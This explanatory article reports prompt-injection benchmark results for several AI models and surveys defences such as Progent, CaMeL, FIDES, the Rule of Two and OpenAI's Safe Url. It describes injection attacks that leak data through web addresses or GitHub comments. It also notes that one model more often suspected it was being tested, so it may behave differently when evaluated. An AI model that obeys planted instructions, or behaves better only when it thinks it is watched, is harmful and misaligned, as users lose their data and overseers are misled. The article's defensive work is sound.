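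Comparisons within a single test are better evidence of progress. On the newer benchmark, attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and less than half as often against Opus 5. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because several Claude releases had achieved perfect or nearly perfect scores on it. Opus 4.5 had done much worse, with an attacker able to beat it 63% of the time given a hundred attempts.

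Comparing attack success rates from different browser tests can be very misleading. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports a rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. The rate for Opus 4.8, a later model, was 31.5%, most likely because the test was harder. The later test used attacks by professional red-teamers, people paid to look for weaknesses, in 129 scenarios that Anthropic selected so that the agent always saw the attack.

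Four Claude models took that later test, with ten attempts per scenario:

| Model | Attempts that succeeded without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without safeguards | Scenarios with a success, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

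Auto mode accounts for much of the good result. Attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half of the scenarios without it and in none with it. The table also gives little evidence that greater capability alone makes models hard to fool, since Mythos 5 is one of Anthropic's strongest models and did far worse than Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to injected instructions.

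The zeros apply only to the browser tests. In the coding tests, where the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario instead of ten, Opus 5 failed in 13 of 40 scenarios without probes and in 4 with them. Anthropic's card gives no coding result for the full auto mode.

### The newest models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers models that came out after Opus 5. PromptArmor, a security company, took professional tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had found in real products. These are its rates for the leading models, as a share of test cases:

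| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |

The ranges for Argon, Astra and the two Claude models overlap, so their order could easily change if the test were repeated. The leaderboard does not include GPT-6.2 Astra. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported that 97.13% of indirect attacks failed against GPT-6 Sol, a different model in the GPT-6 family.

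Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.0% on another. The higher figure comes from PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in alarming results and looked for attacks that still work on the best models. But a real attacker would look for them too, so the higher figure may be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve.

The ranking of models can reverse from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks succeeded at average rates of 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the success rates within fifteen attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

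Models may also behave differently when tested. Fable 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than earlier Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. A model that suspects a test might be more careful than it would be in real use, so the measured rate of successful injections could be too low.

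Tests on finished products should help with some of this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection, describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for injections that work against agent software already in use. Anthropic has published results from similar contests for earlier models, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released that model's system card.

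### Why a hundred attempts are not a hundred independent chances

Published rates often cover one attempt, while an attacker can make many. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that $n$ of them all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For Opus 4.5, $p$ was 0.047. The formula predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts, a little above the reported 33.6%. Within a hundred attempts it predicts 99%, but the reported figure was 63%.

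The formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts because scenarios differ in difficulty. An attacker who has failed fifty times has probably picked a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. In an invented example that fits the data surprisingly well, each attempt has a 7.6% chance of success in 62% of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average for one attempt is still 4.7%, but the success rate can never rise above 62%, however many times the attacker tries.

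| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Predicted if attempts are independent | Predicted if 38% of scenarios never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 33.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 62.0% |

The real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, and other mixtures would fit about as well. The reported figures don't prove that any scenario is safe from an attacker with a thousand attempts or a better method of attack.

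Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Attackers can improve their attempts by learning from each failure, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did against their email assistant, and they can reuse an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally beaten, at least half of them worked again, so the 0.5% average against Opus 4.5 doesn't apply to someone who already has a working attack.

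An average success rate is most misleading for attacks placed on a public web page, which every visiting agent reads. If 100,000 agents read the page and the success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of compromised agents is 200. But because that rate is an average over many different attacks, most pages would probably compromise no agents, while a page with one of the rare effective attacks could compromise tens of thousands.

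### What zero successes can show

Auto mode's score of zero in 129 browser scenarios doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose the true chance of a successful attack in a scenario is $p$, and the scenarios are independent. The chance of seeing no success in $n$ scenarios is then $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean record 5% of the time:

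$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 129 scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3%, so an attacker with ten attempts might still get through in roughly one scenario in 43.

Dividing three by the number of scenarios is safer than dividing it by all 1,290 attempts, because the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. Using the number of attempts would give a much lower upper limit of 0.23%. Trajectory Labs found no successful attacks on Claude Code in 72 scenarios, but dividing three by 72 shows that the true rate could still be about 4%.

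The rule also works only if future attacks and the test attacks are random draws from the same pool. Attackers choose their methods deliberately, and the 2.3% does not apply to someone who invents a new kind of attack. A bigger test would lower the figure without fixing this problem.

Anthropic expects auto mode to resist attacks because its two layers examine different things and so should fail independently. This is plausible for crude attacks, but a convincing story about company policy might get past both layers, because the incoming text looks routine and the action it requests looks like part of the job. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several such checks combined.

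### Whether low rates are good enough

Current models probably resist injected instructions well enough for some uses. Anthropic points out that its testers let attackers practise on the same scenarios used in the test and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt increases their risk of detection. Many jobs can also tolerate an occasional failure. If an agent drafts replies that a person reads before sending, an attack that works once in 500 attempts will mostly waste a little of that person's time. Nasr and colleagues, who are critical of such defences, agree that classifiers are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

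The main reply is that a learned check gives no upper limit on how often a new attack will succeed. A trained model or classifier learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can list the inputs on which it will fail. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove such a defence robust and can only show that strong attempts to break it failed. For example, a test of GPT-5.1 that left out just the fake-reasoning attack would have missed an attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time.

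Dziemian and colleagues note that even attack success rates below 1% can add up to real harm, because an agent may process thousands of outside messages and pages a day. They conclude that developers need defences in the surrounding system as well as better models. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

Before relying on a measured attack success rate, a company should ask what would happen if it jumped to 90% for the week or two it might take to notice and block a new attack. For the agent that drafts replies, the trouble would be short-lived. For the clinic, even if the rate was 0.2% last month, strangers could obtain a large share of its patients' records, and the clinic could not undo the disclosure.

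## Limiting what an agent can reach, do and send

If a clinic can't tolerate a week in which most attacks succeed, it needs limits that hold however often attacks succeed. The simplest ones restrict the data an agent can reach, the actions it can take and the information it can send out, though a fooled model can still do some harm under each of them.

### The reference monitor

The standard way to enforce such limits is much older than language models. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), the report of a panel advising the US Air Force, considered how people with different security clearances could share a computer when one of them might be hostile. It proposed a reference monitor that would check every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. The monitor would do this using a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each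 thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write".

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamperproof, because anyone who can alter it can turn it off.
- The system must always invoke it. Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works.

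GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, met none of them. The hardware normally kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while the operating system was acting on the user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, since it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions and testers had already broken into it several times.

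In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools and checks each call before it runs. Anderson's requirements still help designers find mistakes. Suppose a monitor checks an assistant's outgoing email, but the chat window automatically loads images from the web. Loading an image sends a request to whoever hosts it, so data can leave in that request without being checked. If the agent can edit the monitor's settings file, the monitor isn't tamperproof. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, add that letting a language model write the policy makes the third requirement harder to meet, because people then have more trouble verifying what the monitor enforces.

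Even a perfect monitor is of little use if its policy allows almost everything. The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the access its task needs. For example, OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an agent that recommends products and may need to read the product table in a database. It doesn't need to read other tables or change anything, and the database itself should enforce these limits. When an agent acts for a particular person, OWASP recommends that it use that person's permissions.

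Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, apply the same principle to company records. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they recommend filtering records by the user's permissions before any reach the model. A model that follows an injected instruction can't reveal a record it never received, although it can still misreport the records it did receive.

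### Removing one of three abilities

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) offers a quick way to spot agents that can leak data. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read the attacker's text, access the data and send it out. Willison advises people who connect tools to an agent themselves never to give one agent all three abilities.

It is easy to combine all three abilities by accident. Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that supplied all three in a single tool. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes that outsiders could see.

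Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three properties, Meta recommends having a person approve the agent's actions or using another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes actions such as deleting a file, which changes state without communicating with anyone.

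The difference matters for an inbox assistant that can read new mail, search old mail, and send and delete messages. The table shows what an attacker can no longer do when the designer removes one ability at a time.

| What the designer removes | Harm that disappears | Harm a fooled model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Mail from anyone except trusted senders | Strangers can't get instructions to the model | Anything, if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
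| Access to real private mail | The attacker has nothing private to steal | Send spam or phishing messages from the account |
| Sending to recipients the user hasn't approved | The attacker can't receive stolen mail | Delete messages, or hide an urgent one from the user |
| All sending and all changes to the mailbox | Theft by email and deletion | Give the user a false summary |

An attacker who wants to destroy a mailbox needs only an agent that reads untrusted content and can delete email. Checking for the trifecta would miss this attack. Meta's rule as written covers deletion, but Meta's example of an inbox assistant without property C restricts only sending email, so a designer who copied the example would leave deletion available.

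An agent without property B can also do harm. For example, a coding agent with no access to secrets can still wreck the files it is working on. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ariel Fogel of OWASP calls the trifecta and the Rule of Two helpful heuristics but warns that researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties.

An agent can safely change which two properties it has during a session if the change blocks the path from an attacker's input to a secret and back to the attacker. In Meta's example, an agent researches something on the open web, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The loss must be permanent because the web text, including any instructions in it, remains in the model's context.

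The rule is most restrictive for the tasks people most want to delegate. An assistant that answers email unattended needs all three properties, and requiring a person to approve each message removes much of the benefit. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't fit such background tasks well.

### Privileges that drop as the model reads

The rule that David C passes on from Willison and Bista is finer-grained. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Suppose $n$ people wrote the text now in front of the model, and person $i$ is entitled to perform the set of actions $R_i$. The agent may then perform only the actions that all of them could:

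$$R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

Reading something by another author can shrink this set but never enlarge it. Narisetty and colleagues connect this idea to Biba's integrity model, a classic computer security model. In its low-water mark version, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and can no longer change anything at a higher level.

The inbox assistant starts with all the user's rights. Once it opens a stranger's email, it can no longer delete the user's messages, because the stranger has no right to delete them. The rule therefore stops the destructive attack that a check for the trifecta misses.

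Taken literally, though, the rule lets the assistant keep its browser, because anyone may open a web page. If the assistant read private mail before the stranger's message, that mail is still in its context, and it could send some of it out by adding it to a web address, as happened in the Radware attack. To prevent this, the designer has to start a new session before the assistant reads the stranger's email, or restrict what the assistant can send once it has seen private data.

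The rule also makes the assistant much less useful. Strangers write most of what arrives in many inboxes, so after reading one newsletter the assistant would no longer be allowed to search the user's old mail. It could search again only in a session without the newsletter.

### Rules for each tool call

Removing a tool from an agent prevents its harmless uses as well as its dangerous ones. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that instead decides whether to allow each call. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum amount or a pattern that an address must match. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, it responds to a forbidden call with an error message and lets the agent try something else, but it can instead stop the agent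 or ask the user.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

1. The first policy allows only a search for an email with that sender and subject.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs tools for reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting. Adding them expands the policy, so someone must approve the change.
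3. The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice". A new policy allows posts to that name only. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the 20 emails the agent reads contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The fooled agent tries to send it. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.
5. The agent posts the summary to Slack and finishes the task.

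A language model writes these policies, since nobody could write one by hand for every request. It writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before any outside text can influence it. After each tool call, a model decides whether that kind of call might justify changing the policy, without seeing what the tool returned. If it might, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.

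Ordinary code then compares the two policies. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically, checks whether the new policy would allow any additional calls. If it would, the policy needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement, because the agent's permissions can't grow unless someone approves. An employer or user can also write fixed rules that the model's policies can't override.

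This guarantee doesn't ensure that the permissions are narrow. After step 2, the agent could post to anyone on Slack. If injected text had kept the model from narrowing that rule, the solver would have found no expansion, and the attacker could have had the agent send the summary to someone else in the workspace.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also raises concerns that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand and that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen the rules. The solver protects against this loosening only if whoever reviews the expansion refuses it. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, and attack success on one benchmark fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

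A fooled agent can also do harm with tool calls that the policy allows. It can put lies in the Slack summary, or choose an attacker's product when several would satisfy the user. Shi and colleagues say Progent isn't meant to stop either kind of attack.

Rules on a tool call's arguments also don't check who chose them. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, imagine a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named code repository. Hidden text in a PDF names a different repository. If the policy allows reports to any repository on the site, it would allow this call too. Their system, IntentCap, allows the call only if the repository's name is copied from the user's request. The permission covers one report and expires when the agent uses it. Progent could provide the same protection with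 a rule that allows only the repository the user named, if the model that writes the policy includes one.

### Limits on totals, time and place

Default-deny means blocking any action that no rule allows. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson consider it the most important design pattern for agent security because it works even while the model is misbehaving. But a monitor that checks each call separately can still allow a lot of harm in total, for example by approving a thousand payments of $99 under a rule that permits payments under $100.

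A spending limit like the shop's refund cap fixes this by keeping a running total, though an attacker can still take everything up to the limit. Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend "circuit breakers", which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

AWS describes how an agent can request temporary credentials with fewer permissions than its usual ones, using a separate set for each tool. If an attacker steals the credential for the calendar tool, it gives access only to the calendar, and only until it expires. The time limit does little if a prompt injection causes the agent to misuse the credential immediately.

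A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's programs run. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or network connection, so the sandbox also covers code the agent writes. A rule on tool calls, by contrast, may allow the agent to run a script without checking what the script does.

The security company Sophos describes two examples of such limits. The agent OpenClaw can run its tool calls in a separate container for each session, but users have to turn this on, and the boundary isn't perfect, according to its documentation. A tool called nono uses the operating system's kernel to enforce a list of what the agent may access, and keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's memory. Attackers can sometimes misuse commands that such a list permits. Even in a sound sandbox, a fooled agent can ruin whatever is inside, which usually includes the project the user wanted help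 with.

### How approvals work

An approval is a user's permission for an action that the policy would otherwise stop. The monitor holds the request, shows it to the user and lets it proceed only if the user agrees.

Approving a draft in Meta's inbox assistant covers one message, while approving an expansion in Progent covers every later call that fits the new rule. Users can also set Progent to refuse all expansions, approve all of them, or automatically approve only those for certain tools, such as tools that read trusted local data. In the Progent paper's tests, about 6% of policy updates needed approval.

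The monitor should show the user the actual recipient and contents of the request, because a fooled model might describe a theft as a calendar update. The agent must also be unable to approve the request itself, which needs care if it can click buttons on the user's screen.

Rittenhouse and Johnson would send every high-impact action to a person for approval, however confident the system is, and let low-impact actions run unattended. People who see too many requests start approving them without reading them, so it makes sense to ask rarely. The person approving an action can also be fooled. The Radware email might well have convinced a busy employee that the compliance system was real.

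### Checking what leaves

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis to decide where to put some of its checks. A source is any way an attacker can influence the agent, such as an email. A sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link. An attack needs both, so a check at the sink can stop the attack even if the malicious email goes undetected.

Opening a web page can send data out, as it did in the Radware attack, but this sink is easy to overlook because it looks like reading. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed links. Planted text caused it to make unintended outgoing requests with a probability of about 0.89, and checks on the agent's visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. A defender therefore has to inspect the requests themselves. Inspecting them one at a time isn't always enough, because an attacker can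 split a secret across several requests, although splitting made leaks much less reliable in the paper's tests.

OpenAI calls its check on outgoing web requests Safe Url. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted websites wouldn't be enough. A trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users would learn to ignore them.

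Safe Url instead uses an index of public web addresses, compiled by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it is, the agent may open it, because an address that became public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. If it isn't, the software either blocks the address and prompts the agent to try another way, or shows the user the address with a warning that it may include information from the conversation. The address in the Radware attack ended with an employee's encoded details, so it would almost certainly have been missing from the index.

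Some requests for confirmation concern links the user would want. OpenAI gives the example of a link to a car search that reveals the user lives in London. The search may need that information, but the user should know that the link sends it. Every link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it needs confirmation. An address the user typed counts as safe, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

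The lookup tests whether an address is new, which is only a rough guide to whether it contains a secret. A sequence of public addresses can still leak small amounts of information, as the alphabet links did with Claude. Embrace The Red suggests making this harder by preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session. It also notes that OpenAI's developers have to remember to use the check everywhere. An earlier version was missing from the macOS and iOS apps, the kind of failure that Anderson's "always invoked" requirement is meant to prevent.

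### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers people who handle especially sensitive data a setting called Lockdown Mode, which removes most of the sinks. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so a prompt injection can't make ChatGPT send data to an attacker's server by opening a page. The setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files, and blocks network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.

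Connected apps are harder to deal with because many people need them for their work. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises them to allow an action that changes something only if they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result. For example, a comment added to a shared document could reveal a secret to an outsider who can read the document.

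An injection in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still fool the model into giving the user a wrong answer. OpenAI says data may also leak through apps that remain enabled, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat. It has no effect on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has separate controls, including a list of permitted domains.

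Lockdown Mode effectively applies the Rule of Two by removing most of property C. It protects users from the Radware attack mainly by disabling Deep Research, so they also lose that feature.

### Fixed rules and checks made by another model

Lockdown Mode, a spending limit, Safe Url's lookup and Progent's comparison of policies all run as ordinary code, so persuasive text can't change their decisions. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode can use context that is hard to write into a rule, such as whether deleting a particular folder makes sense for the task, but they are models, so attackers may fool them too.

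Some systems combine rules enforced by code with a model's judgment. In Progent, code enforces the rules, but a model writes most of them. Meta hopes that "oversight agents" will eventually take over some of the approvals that the Rule of Two now requires from people. An agent with all three of the rule's properties would then be safe only as long as the overseer wasn't fooled. Rittenhouse and Johnson reject that kind of arrangement, writing that "the model is never the control," as Help Net Security reports.

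One way to find out how much a design relies on models is to assume that every model that reads the attacker's text does what the attacker wants, and then list what the agent can still do. With Progent, for example, the agent can still make any call permitted by the first policy, the fixed rules or an expansion someone has approved.

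## Keeping untrusted content away from decisions

Progent limits which tool calls an agent can make, but the model that chooses the calls still reads the attacker's text. Other designs keep that text, and any instructions planted in it, away from the model that chooses the calls.

### One model plans and another reads

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and the designer assumes an attacker may control it at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

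Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of VAR1. The controller hands the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

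If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything. But it can still write a false summary, or one that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

Willison allows one exception to the separation. The controller may pass the privileged model an answer from a fixed list of categories, because it can check that the answer is on the list. It must never pass on free text, which could contain the injection.

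Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and more awkward to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would undo the protection. He also hadn't noticed that the pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values that go into them, such as the address an email is sent to.

### How CaMeL sends Bob his document

Researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw and designed a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025) explains the system in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using the researchers' example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name.

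CaMeL turns the request into a program before it opens any file. The planning model sees the request but not the notes, and it writes in a restricted version of Python. Simplified, the program looks like this:

```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
name     = quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
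send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program one step at a time. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. When the program computes a new value, the interpreter derives its tags from those of the values used to compute it. The address came from the notes, so it is as untrusted as they are. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and don't grant access.

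The interpreter checks the user's policy when it reaches the last line. In Willison's account, the email goes out automatically only if the recipient's address is already trusted under that policy. Otherwise the system can prompt the user to approve the email.

Suppose an attacker adds an instruction to the notes saying to report the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction. If it does, a plain dual-model system would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's interpreter stops before sending because the address is unfamiliar and came from the notes. The attacker also can't make the assistant search the mailbox for passwords, because no line of the program does that and nothing in the notes can add one.

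The attacker still has some influence. The planted text could name a different document, or give the address of another contact the user trusts. A policy can limit this by checking that the recipient is already allowed to read the document. But the user may want to share a document that Bob couldn't read before, and the same rule would block that honest request. The user then has to decide, and might approve an address that looks plausible.

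Policies like this are difficult to get right. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule that CaMeL used for payments in a benchmark. Roughly, the recipient must come only from the user's request and must be allowed to see the payment details. This stops the agent from paying a bill for the user when the recipient's details are in the invoice. The rule also doesn't check where the amount came from, so if a user asks the agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, planted text can inflate the payment.

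*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) names these two kinds of attack. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent do something outside the user's task, such as searching for passwords. In outcome manipulation, the agent does the task but the attacker changes the result, as with the bouquet. Fixing the program in advance prevents hijacking, but preventing outcome manipulation requires a policy on the values.

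### How FIDES labels data

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planning model choose one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how it uses labels to decide what that model may see and do. The underlying technique, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), labels most commonly record two properties:

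- Integrity is whether the data is trusted or untrusted.
- Confidentiality is who may read the data. The label can be as simple as "public" or "private", or it can list the permitted readers.

When the agent derives something new from several pieces of data, the result is trusted only if every piece is trusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read all of the pieces. If $y$ is derived from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

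$$\text{readers}(y) = \text{readers}(x_1) \cap \dots \cap \text{readers}(x_n).$$

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply automatically.

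By default, FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything the model was shown, because nobody can say precisely which parts influenced the output. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- A consequential action may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted.
- Data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data.

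With labels alone, a single untrusted email would make the whole conversation untrusted and block every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this with hidden variables. When part of a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The rest of the result stays visible, whereas Willison's pattern hides all of it.

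For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The planning model fetches the emails into a variable, has a quarantined model store a summary in a second variable, and sends the contents of the second. The planning model reads no untrusted content, so its choice of tool and recipient is trusted even though the message isn't. A policy can relax the first rule to allow an untrusted message only when the tool and recipient are trusted. An instruction injected into an email could still make the summary blank.

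### The GitHub attack, step by step

Microsoft applies these labels to an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding assistants connected to GitHub. The attacker opens an issue in a public repository that asks the agent to add a comment containing information from a private repository. The victim's agent can access both repositories, so if it follows the instruction, it publishes the private data.

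The table follows a fooled agent with hidden variables turned off, so the planning model reads the attacker's text directly.

| What the agent does | Label of what it reads | Label of the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the user's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Reads the attacker's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| Obeys it and reads the private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
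| Tries to post a public comment | – | The check blocks the comment |

The data hasn't leaked, even though the model did everything the attacker wanted. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, never breaks the rule against combining them, so it can finish without interrupting the user.

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a similar attack, in which a fake bug report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post it. The comment tool accepts only public data, so the agent cannot post the secrets. The tool for changing files cannot run once the agent has read anything untrusted, so an instruction to sabotage the code would also fail. The developer can choose to send blocked calls to the user for approval. Hidden variables, which are on by default, keep the planted instruction from reaching the planning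 model.

In this set-up, the comment tool checks confidentiality but not integrity, so a fooled agent could still post a misleading comment. Security also depends on the labels being correct. Microsoft notes that its software treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label the tool that reads private files, the check would not stop the theft.

### Why labels spread, and how to make exceptions

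Combining labels can only make them more restrictive. One untrusted source makes everything derived from it untrusted, and each new document can only shrink the set of permitted readers. If an agent reads private emails from ten people, the user is probably the only person allowed to read all ten, so the agent can't send its conclusions to anyone else. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation: after an untrusted issue enters the conversation, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless someone explicitly removes it.

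More detailed labels slow the spread. For instance, mail servers can verify a sender's address, so an agent could trust the address but not the message. But many useful tasks require information to cross a boundary, so the policy needs exceptions for them. *Declassification* lets more people see a piece of data than its label allows. *Endorsement* lets the agent treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose.

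Costa and colleagues show how a small endorsement works. A user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, to create a calendar event. The planning model's next step depends on whether there is a request, so it sends that question to the quarantined model, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. The policy allows the agent to act on that one bit. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a hidden variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing the contents.

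An attacker can still fake a meeting request and get a bogus event into the calendar, but a "yes" can't carry an instruction to delete files. The agent can also choose from a longer list, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. An answer from a list of $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is under 1.6 for those three. The effects of the options matter more than the number of bits, because an attacker who controls the answer can now get the email forwarded.

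Counting bits is an even worse guide to declassification, because a single bit from one of the clinic's records may be the whole secret.

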